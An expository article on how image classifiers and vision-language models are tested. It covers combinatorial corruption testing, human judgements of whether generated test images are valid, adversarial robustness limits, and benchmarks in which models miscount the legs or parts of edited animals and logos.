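κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.70 then gives a κ of 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The measured values stayed below about 0.45, no better than researchers had found with older models.

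To check that the distortions left enough information to classify the images, Li and colleagues trained one classifier on over 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. A network can therefore classify most of these images correctly, though possibly by using cues that people cannot see. At the highest distortion levels, many of the images are probably no longer valid inputs.

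*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary corruptions still cause failures. The researchers tested 50 ways of altering images on two systems that search for similar pictures, requiring that an altered photo still retrieve pictures of the same category. Simulated weather was one of two techniques they singled out for causing many failures while keeping the photos fairly realistic. One of the systems had been trained on two billion LAION images, so seeing bad weather in training had not prevented these failures. However, De Silva and colleagues used only one strength for each technique, and they warn that milder or stronger settings might change how the techniques rank.

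### Combinations of corruptions

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but a camera image can have fog, motion blur and poor light at once. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, point out that a lane detector might work with fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "not applied" as level 0, need 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests, and a fourth raises the number to 1,296. Testers of conventional software have the same problem with combinations of settings, and they deal with it by combinatorial testing. They build a covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of values from any two settings occurs at least once. For three perturbations at six levels, 36 tests are enough. The tester can run all 36 pairs of levels for the first two perturbations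 and set the third to the sum of those levels, minus 6 if the sum is above 5.

A covering array relies on the assumption that most failures occur when only a few settings coincide. It is good at exposing failures, but it doesn't estimate how well a classifier does on the combinations it leaves out. Arif and colleagues built the tool TestifAI to make that estimate.

A single test in TestifAI applies one combination to a whole set of labelled photos. The combination (2, 4, 2), for instance, might mean contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and blur at level 2. Its robustness score is the share of photos that the network still classifies correctly:

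r_σ = (1/|D|) · Σ I(M(π_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ)

Here σ is the combination, π_σ(xᵢ) is photo i after the changes, M is the network, and |D| is the number of photos. This is the ordinary accuracy formula applied to altered photos. TestifAI runs only the tests with at most two perturbations and predicts the rest:

| Perturbations applied | Number of tests | What TestifAI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Runs it |
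| One | 3 × 5 = 15 | Runs them |
| Two | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 | Runs them |
| Three | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Predicts them |

The simplest way to predict the score for combined perturbations is to assume that they act independently and multiply their individual scores. Suppose the network scores 0.9 with contrast alone, 0.8 with scale alone and 0.7 with blur alone. The predicted score for contrast and scale together is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and for all three it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

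The tests with two perturbations show whether this assumption holds. Arif and colleagues compare the measured scores r̂ with the predicted scores r by the statistic

χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N)

where N is the number of photos in each test. With a prediction of 0.72 and 1,000 photos, a measured score of 0.71 adds about 0.5 to the sum, and a score of 0.65 adds about 24. If the predictions were right, each test would add about 1 on average, so a 24 is a strong sign that the two perturbations interact.

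Multiplying the scores has a flaw even when the perturbations don't interact, because it counts the network's ordinary mistakes more than once. One of the tested networks, an object detector for road scenes, had an accuracy of 82.2% on unaltered images. Three harmless perturbations would each leave the score at 0.822, but the formula would predict a combined score of 0.822³, or about 0.56. To remove this error, a tester can divide each score by the accuracy on unaltered images, multiply the results, and then multiply once by that accuracy. In this example, that gives the correct score, 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.822 = 0.822.

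TestifAI's main method doesn't rely on the assumption. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the tests it has run. Each training example pairs a combination with whether the network classified one photo correctly. Each tree splits these examples into small groups using questions such as "is blur above 2?" For a given combination, the tree returns the share of correct answers in the matching group, and the forest averages the results of 100 trees. A user can then ask for the average score over any region, such as all combinations with zoom above 2.

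### What an estimated score can miss

Arif and colleagues tried TestifAI on one language task and four vision tasks: recognising handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photos, objects in road scenes and German traffic signs. For comparison, they ran every combination in full.

TestifAI reports an error of less than 7% for aggregate scores, which are averages over many combinations. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in such an average. If TestifAI predicts 0.6 and 0.8 for two combinations whose true scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the average is exactly right even though each prediction is off by 0.2. For single combinations, more than 90% of the errors were within 0.1, but that count includes the tests the forest had trained on. If all the larger errors fell among the 125 predicted tests, up to 17% of those predictions would be off by more than 0.1.

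The largest prediction errors are likely when severe perturbations are combined, which is also where a tester most needs a warning. TestifAI had run none of the 27 tests in the region with all three perturbations at level 3 or higher, and its error in the average score there reached 0.109 on one task. A forest predicts by averaging results from its training tests, so it cannot predict a score below the lowest of them. If that lowest score is 0.4, from a pair of perturbations, and adding a third lowers the network's score to 0.2, the forest will still predict at least 0.4.

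Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings by checking its predictions against real results from tests with three perturbations. A user who runs only tests with fewer perturbations won't have those results, and may get somewhat larger errors. Arif and colleagues suggest running a few tests with three perturbations if a tester suspects that the perturbations interact, and found that this improved the predictions.

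Running all 216 tests on 10,000 photos takes 2,160,000 inferences, or runs of the network on one image. TestifAI avoids 58% of these by leaving out the 125 tests with three perturbations. It also works through the photos in batches of 100 and stops a test once the share of correct answers settles, which raised the total saving to between 61.6% and 83% on the vision tasks. With four perturbations at six levels, it would need to run 171 of the 1,296 tests, or 13%, even before stopping any of them early.

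A predicted score also doesn't provide a counterexample. A prediction of 0.504 means that the network should fail on about half the photos, but it doesn't show which ones. The tester still has to run the combination to get an image that a developer can inspect or add to a regression suite.

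## Do people accept the generated test images as valid?

A failed test shows a fault in a classifier only if the altered image still belongs to the task and still has the label that the test harness expects. Developers usually assume that both conditions hold, because test generators start from a labelled image and change it in small steps. Suppose a generator reshapes a handwritten 5 until the classifier stops returning "5". The harness reports a failure even if the result is a smear with no right answer, or looks like a 6, which would make "6" the correct answer. Researchers have shown generated images to people to find out how often this happens.

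### Five generators and 220 raters

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five generators. Two change pixels directly: DeepXplore, in a version modified to test a single network, and DLFuzz, which adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images resembling its training data. Sinvad alters the list of numbers from which the model generates an image, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of the model's first layers. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing, moves the drawing's control points and converts it back to pixels.

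Each generator produced 200 images that made a classifier fail, 100 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 100 for photos of house numbers. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. The digits all started as a 5 and the ImageNet pictures as a pizza. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people looked at each image and either picked a class or said it didn't belong to the task. If they disagreed about whether it belonged, Riccio and Tonella left the image out.

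The house numbers gave the worst results. The last column follows from the percentages that Riccio and Tonella published.

| Generator | Reported failures | Raters agreed about validity | Valid | Valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | 4 |

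A harness would report 500 failures here, but the raters confirmed only 114. The harness's count also makes the five generators look equally good, although DeepXplore produced ten times as many confirmed failures as DeepJanus. Validity alone is not enough, since people accepted 67 of Sinvad's images as house numbers but only six as a 5. Even if all 26 images that split the raters were fair tests, Sinvad's total would rise only to 32.

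On MNIST, people accepted at least 81% of each generator's images as valid. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepJanus preserved the label in 92% to 99% of their valid images, but Sinvad and Feature Perturbations preserved it in only 58% and 54%. On ImageNet, every generator preserved the label in at least 83% of its valid images, though these rates are rough because each generator had only 20 images. The trouble with house numbers may be partly due to the original photos, which are small and can be hard to read.

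The search probably adds to the problem. It stops when the classifier no longer labels the image a 5, which is also what a good classifier should do when the digit stops being a 5. The better the classifier, the more of its apparent failures will be images that no longer show a 5. This explanation fits an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, which found that failures generated for a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one.

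### Programs that check validity

Showing every image to two people is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from the classifier's training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt copy is too poor, the checker rejects the image. DAIV sets the cut-off where it best separates the training images from unrelated pictures, such as photos of clothes for a digit classifier. SelfOracle sets it so that a chosen share of normal images, here 0.01%, would be rejected.

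The checkers agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted about 88% of the same images, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often.

Neither checker tests whether an image still matches its original label, and some of their errors were large. Among DeepXplore's handwritten digits, SelfOracle accepted all 18 images that people had rejected and rejected 60 of the 75 that people had accepted. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unfamiliar to the checker, even if anyone can read the digit. On ImageNet, both checkers accepted every image, including six that people had rejected. Riccio and Tonella think the autoencoder learns to rebuild almost anything because ImageNet photos are so varied.

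*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a method that combines several measures of how much an altered image differs from the original with a limited number of human judgements. The method uses active learning to choose which images people judge.

### Newer generative models

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with three kinds of generative model. The first was a variational autoencoder, which started from real test images. The second was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to draw images that another network can't tell from real ones. The third was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture step by step, following a text prompt. The search made random changes to the numbers behind each image and kept the versions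 that did most to lower

(confidence in the right class) − (highest confidence in any other class)

Once the value falls below zero, the classifier has made an error and the search stops. Each model had 100 starting images, and 364 people judged the results, again two per image. The table below shows the counts for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of failures, then how many were valid, then how many of those kept their label.

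| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures on photos and the fewest on digits. It took about 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image, while the GAN took less than 0.002 seconds. Even in the diffusion model's best result, on pizza, one in seven reported failures was not a confirmed error.

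Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less valid or less likely to keep their label. Their results for house numbers look like an exception. The diffusion model caused 66 failures with small steps and 95 with large ones, but the number that were valid and kept their label fell from 15 to four.

Later work has tried to keep the generator closer to typical images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), this raised the share of MNIST failures that people accepted as examples of the original class from 44% to 80%. But only two people assessed the images, and the 44% was 11 images out of 25. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets people answer "unsure" and reports the share of "unsure" images as an ambiguity score. That seems better than dropping disputed images, which hides how many there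 were.

*DILLEMA* (2025) reports much higher rates for a method that edits existing photos with a diffusion model and a language model. People judged that the original label still fit 299 of 300 edited ImageNet photos. In driving scenes, they judged that the pedestrians were still present in 11 of the 13 images on which they reached a consensus. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the 300 photos were a random sample of all the edits, while Riccio and Tonella and Maryam and colleagues showed people only images that had fooled a classifier.

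### Measuring how much change people tolerate

People can also set a limit once, which a program then applies to any number of new images. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) is based on the principle that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect a model's either.

Such a limit needs a unit. The strength setting of a filter is a poor one, because brightening a dark photo may reveal a car while brightening a pale one may hide it. Hu and colleagues therefore defined the visual change between an original image x and an altered image x′ as

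Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0, if people can't see the change or it improves the image

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains. A perfect copy has a VIF of 1. If frost reduces a photo's VIF to 0.3, the visual change is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people photos for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each photo showed a car. They tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered photos for each kind and five people per photo. Nobody saw two versions of the same photo. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this point was 0.84. Up to a visual change of 0.91, people's answers stayed about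 as consistent as they were for barely altered photos.

Each limit becomes a requirement that a harness can check:

- Over altered photos with Δᵥ ≤ 0.84, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the originals.
- Over altered photos with Δᵥ ≤ 0.91, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered photos.

The second requirement is an invariance test and needs no labels. A frosted photo with a visual change of 0.88 would count towards it but not the first.

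ImageNet-C's brightness changes go beyond the limit people tolerated in this experiment, so some of the model failures it reports may be unfair. Its frost stays below the human limit, so it leaves out images that people could still recognise.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this does not necessarily mean that they performed badly. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell by 0.45 percentage points from 99.53%, and the estimate of that fall had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, ResNet-50 could have passed only by being about one point more accurate on noisy photos than on the originals, which would put its accuracy above 100%.

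The requirements are lenient in another respect, since people would probably tolerate stronger changes if they had more than a fifth of a second to look. The limits also apply only to one task and one kind of photo. For the small photos in CIFAR-10, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

### Small changes that do alter the label

A harness can also report a false pass, if a change alters the right answer and the model keeps the old one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such images within the noise limits that researchers use to measure robust accuracy. They wanted an altered image x* such that

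f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier's answer, O is the label people give, and ε is the limit on the change. The classifier gets the original right, so it fails a sensitivity test if it gives the same answer for x*.

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits, limiting the changes to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each digit, a program found the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the changes. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of raters agreed on a new one.

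The program changed the label of 21% of digits with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. Working by hand with the limit of 0.4, the researcher changed 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often different networks agreed with people about the program's successful images:

| Network | Agreement with people, limit 0.3 | Agreement with people, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 51% |
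| Mądry and colleagues' training, limit 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 0% | 8% |

The networks built to withstand noise agreed with people least. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against noise, agreement with people fell as they raised the limit on noise strength in training.

Another network had a mathematical proof that it would still classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the program's 100 images at that limit, including those whose label had not changed, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the original label stays correct for every image within the limit, and people thought the label was no longer correct for many of these images.

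Such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are all centred and upright. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally, and that noise of up to 0.4 leaves this clue intact. The clue survives noise better than the strokes that distinguish a 3 from a 5, so training a network to ignore noise can push it towards shortcuts like counting bright pixels.

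Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Someone with such a measure could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

### Attacked photos that people also misread

The limits on MNIST are roughly ten times the usual limit for colour photos, 8 out of 255, so the digits alone don't show that standard robustness tests have this fault. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for it in CIFAR-10 at the usual limit. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from a previous best of about 71% on RobustBench, and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked photos.

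Three members of the research group and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified these photos. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a photo as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 photos, or 28% of the network's apparent errors, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid photos, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class. The remaining invalid photos showed nothing clear.

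| | All 10,000 photos | The 9,273 valid photos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures are upper estimates because they assume that people would correctly classify every photo that the network got right. They also do not measure people's robust accuracy, since the attack targeted the network and not the raters.

A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target for this test. To reach it, a network would have to return "horse" for photos in which people see some other animal, which is the error that Tramèr and colleagues provoked on purpose. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of many training runs, and the curves level off near 90% no matter how much computing power goes into training. This closely matches the human estimate, but that estimate comes from only three raters in one research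 group, so the match is weak evidence that invalid photos explain the ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid photos from the benchmark. But their 727 photos came from an attack on one network, and an attack on another would produce different ones, so people might have to rate photos again for each new network. They also cite earlier work which found that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily than those made by attacking an ordinary one. If so, the share of invalid photos will grow as networks become more robust. For this network, invalid photos account for only some of the errors. The other 1,902 errors were on photos whose original class at least one rater could still identify.

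## Animals with extra legs: counting in edited images

Most of the tests described so far are invariance tests, but asking a model to count the legs of an animal edited to have an extra one is a sensitivity test. It can show whether the model identifies the subject of a photo and then answers from what is usually true of that subject, without using the rest of the image.

Some earlier tests used images in which two features suggested different labels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified them by shape, while standard ImageNet networks tended to go by texture and answer "elephant". Such a picture shows which feature a network relies on, but it isn't strictly a counterexample because it has no single right label. Counting avoids this problem. If a photo is edited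 to show a dog with five legs, the right answer is five, even though dogs normally have four.

### One extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built a benchmark of such images called VLMBias. For the animals, they asked a language model to list 100 well-known species. They then had the image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and edit the picture to add a leg. They checked the results by eye and kept one picture per species if it clearly showed three or five legs. This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

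They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, usually by adding or removing one element. For the seventh group, they invented grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a pattern that one cell breaks. The benchmark has 1,392 images, including three sizes of each picture.

The models answered three questions about each subject. For a five-legged dog, these were:

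- "How many legs does this animal have?"
- "Count the legs of this animal."
- "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

The first two don't name the animal or suggest a number. Vo and colleagues wanted any bias towards the usual answer to come from the picture, whereas in several earlier benchmarks the question contained a misleading statement.

They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. As a control, they first asked 132 questions about 66 unedited pictures, and all five models answered them all correctly. This shows that the models could identify the subjects and recall the usual facts about them, but they may not have counted anything, because a model that returned "4" for every mammal would also have scored 100%.

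On the counting questions in the main test, the average accuracy was 17.05%:

| Subject | Correct | Usual answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% | 3.7% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 0.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 1.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 4.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% | 0.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% | 34.1% |

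The illusions don't fit well in this average. Their questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%, and half of their pictures are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average accuracy would be 11.4%.

On the third question, all five models correctly answered "yes" for every original picture, but only 25.11% of their answers for the edited ones were correct. Vo and colleagues also showed the models the original and edited animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", but the models gave it only 11.76% of the time. These two results are weaker evidence than the counts, since vision-language models tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows.

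People can easily see the extra legs when they have time to look. In a test with 78 people, those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.75% of edited pictures. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right half the time, and about a third of their answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. At a glance, then, people make the same mistake as the models. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so these figures are rough.

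### What the wrong answers have in common

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that counts badly from one that doesn't count. Suppose two models each give the right answer for 10 of 100 images of five-legged dogs. For the remaining 90, the first always answers "4", while the second answers 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 about 15 times each. The first probably relies on dogs usually having four legs, while the second is just poor at counting.

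To tell these apart, Vo and colleagues measured the bias rate:

bias rate = (answers that match the usual one) / (all answers)

The two imaginary models have bias rates of 90% and 15%. The real models averaged 75.70%, and about nine in ten of their wrong answers were the usual answer.

When the edit is small, the bias rate can overstate how often models answer without counting. If only one leg is added, a model that counts but misses a partly overlapping leg will also give the usual number. But some models trained to point at objects counted most of the same legs correctly, so overlapping legs can't explain a bias rate of 94%.

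The patterned grids show that the usual answer doesn't have to come from the internet. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could have learned their counts in training, yet 43.5% of the answers wrongly followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Another 34.1% were wrong in other ways, which suggests that the models also had trouble with counting itself.

### Removing the background and adding hints

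Removing the background doesn't change the number of legs or stripes, so it shouldn't affect the answer. When Vo and colleagues did this for all seven subjects, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The background had evidently helped trigger the usual answer.

However, other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27%. The increase in correct answers accounted for only about half of the drop in usual answers, so the models relied less on the usual count without becoming good at counting.

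Instructions helped much less. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe, lowered accuracy by 4.49 points.

Vo and colleagues also gave two models a pair of labelled examples, one animal with four legs and one with five, and then added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. On the animal pictures, this changed the results as follows:

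| | Correct | Usual count | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no help | 9.5% | 79.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1, examples and hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini, no help | 0.2% | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 78.7% |

With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual count but still got nearly every answer wrong, so accuracy alone barely reflects the hint's effect.

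GPT-4.1's gain may be less impressive than it looks. The example of an unusual animal always had five legs, and so did 68 of the 91 test animals. A model could score about 75% by answering "5" whenever it received the hint, without using the picture.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) studies worked examples on a wider range of tasks, including counting legs and naming the colour of animals shown in colours they never have in life.

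### CounterCount

VLMBias has two weaknesses as a test of whether models use what an image shows. Most edits change the count by one, and some pictures require counting to large numbers, as on a Go board with 19 lines each way. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by using mostly small numbers and often making larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels.

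The dataset has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, from geckos to the Starbucks logo. Google's image generator Nano Banana generated an ordinary version of each subject and then changed the number of one part, while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The researchers checked each pair by hand and regenerated any that failed.

Most of the published results come from multiple-choice questions. Every question offered the usual count, the correct count and two other numbers. For a parrot with four legs, for example, the options were two, three, four and five, in random order.

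A majority vote of 25 people who had passed a screening test scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. A typical person would score lower, because both the screening and the voting raise the score. If each voter were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Still, the vote establishes that the pictures have a clear right answer.

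The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. Fourteen of them had publicly available weights, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were closed models released in mid-2026. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the edited ones, while Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got 64.6%.

The models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers on the edited pictures and made other mistakes in 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with about 33% if a model chose at random among the three wrong options. When the models had to supply a number themselves, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the usual count 39.3% of the time, so the answer options don't seem to be the cause.

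The 77% is a share of CounterCount's errors, so it can't be compared directly with VLMBias's 75.70%, which is a share of all answers. As a share of all answers, CounterCount's bias rate was 39.1%. The gap between 39.1% and 75.70% doesn't measure how much models improved in a year, because the two benchmarks use different pictures and edits.

Models returned the usual count much more often when a part was removed (a bias rate of 64% to 67%) than when one was added (22% to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. A model may also assume that a missing leg is hidden behind another, which is often a sensible guess in ordinary photos. The error with missing parts is probably more serious in practice, since three-legged dogs exist outside edited images, unlike five-headed giraffes.

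Accuracy on edited pictures also varied by subject, at 82% for housing but only 20% for insects and other crawling creatures. These animals often have six or eight legs, and models count less accurately as numbers rise. But 73% of the answers for them were the usual count, so difficulty with larger numbers probably doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

The two benchmarks gave different results on whether larger models do worse. On VLMBias, the larger model in each of two open families had a bias rate 13 to 15 points higher than the smaller one. On CounterCount, larger models were generally more accurate and less biased, except in the Gemma 3 family. The VLMBias comparison includes only four models, so it is weak evidence that larger models generally rely more on the usual count.

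### Can't see, or doesn't use?

A model might return "4" for a five-legged dog because its image encoder, the network that turns the picture into numbers, loses information about the fifth leg. It might also return "4" when the numbers still contain that information but the language model doesn't use it correctly. A better encoder would address the first fault, while the second would require changing how the language model uses the encoder's output.

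Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, using the encoder output of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, for thousands of pictures. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time on new pictures. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the output of the model's last layer was right 89.08% of the time, so that output still contained information that distinguished the two kinds of picture.

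The classifier may not have used the legs, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the information was present. If only the five-legged pictures went through the extra editing step, the classifier could have learned to detect faint traces of the editing, much as classifiers trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 photos learned from invisible noise. The full model also counted poorly in general. It was right only 65.52% of the time when distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, a task that involves no animal and no usual count.

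Alzahrani and colleagues changed the image, the question or the model's internal calculations to see whether the answers improved. They first replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal", and accuracy hardly changed. The models still gave the usual answer when the question didn't name the subject, so the picture must have triggered it. Vo and colleagues also found that naming the animal made no difference to leg counts, though naming the game made models much worse at counting chess pieces.

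Alzahrani and colleagues then kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal. The blur leaves the number of legs unchanged but makes the species harder to identify. If the models couldn't detect the legs, blurring the surroundings shouldn't help much. But average accuracy on edited pictures rose by 4.3 points, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. A sharp leg can still reveal that the animal is a bird, so the test may understate the effect.

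**Warnings.** They also warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. This raised average accuracy by the same 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The warning adds no information about the picture, so apart from any lucky guesses, the models must already have had enough information to answer those extra cases correctly. People's accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%.

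Many newer models can reason at length before they answer. Alzahrani and colleagues switched this off by default and capped answers at 128 tokens. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points on open questions. The 49.5% average may therefore understate what people get from models that normally reason first, though these gains come from a single run and the two closed models weren't tested this way.

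**Attention.** Language models weight each part of their input by a calculation called attention. For every patch of the image, the model computes a score z, and the patch's share of the attention is

exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

where the sum runs over all the parts of the input. In two models, the patches showing the counted parts had received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in one and 19.6% in the other. This is only a correlation, and clearer pictures could produce both more attention and better answers.

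Alzahrani and colleagues therefore raised the attention directly. They added log α to the scores of those patches, which multiplies exp(z) by α. If an image has 100 patches with equal scores and five show legs, the legs get 5% of the attention. Setting α to 3 raises their share to 15/(15 + 95), or about 14%. In some versions, they also removed all attention to the rest of the image.

Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, by an average of 3.3 points. The method only reweights information already inside the model, so the gain supports the view that the models underuse that information. The size of the gain is less certain because the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best, which inflates the measured improvement. The method also needs a person to mark the parts to be counted first, so it is a diagnostic test rather than a practical fix.

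All of these tests suggest that models sometimes fail to use visual information they have encoded, but the gains are small. Editing the pictures lowered average accuracy by 42.1 points, and each intervention recovered about a tenth of that or less. The remaining errors might have the same cause, if the interventions were too weak to overcome it, or the encoder might never have captured the relevant details. The high share of answers giving the usual count makes the first explanation more likely for most of these errors, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model that couldn't detect the extra leg would also be likely to answer "4".

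### What a higher score could mean

VLMBias's main results are from 2025, and later models may score far higher. The improvement could come from better vision, longer reasoning or training on similar images, and we can't tell which from the average score alone.

Models trained to point at objects show that better counting can raise accuracy. Moondream 2B, a very small model by current standards, has a counting function that returns one set of coordinates per object. Vo and colleagues counted the coordinates, and the result was right for 74.36% of the animal questions. Molmo 72B scored 90.11% on the animal questions where it used pointing, compared with 48.90% overall. However, Moondream scored zero on the patterned grids.

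The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In models that reason before answering, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, to about 40% on some of the questions, and then fell. The fall may only mean that harder questions lead to longer reasoning. GPT-5 scored 30.72% on VLMBias and o4-mini scored 20.25%, but more than half of that gain came from chess pieces. GPT-5 scored 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals.

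Software tools also had an uneven effect. When o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge pictures, it did so for only 29.66% of questions. Its average accuracy in those cases was 51.59%, but only 8.33% for animals.

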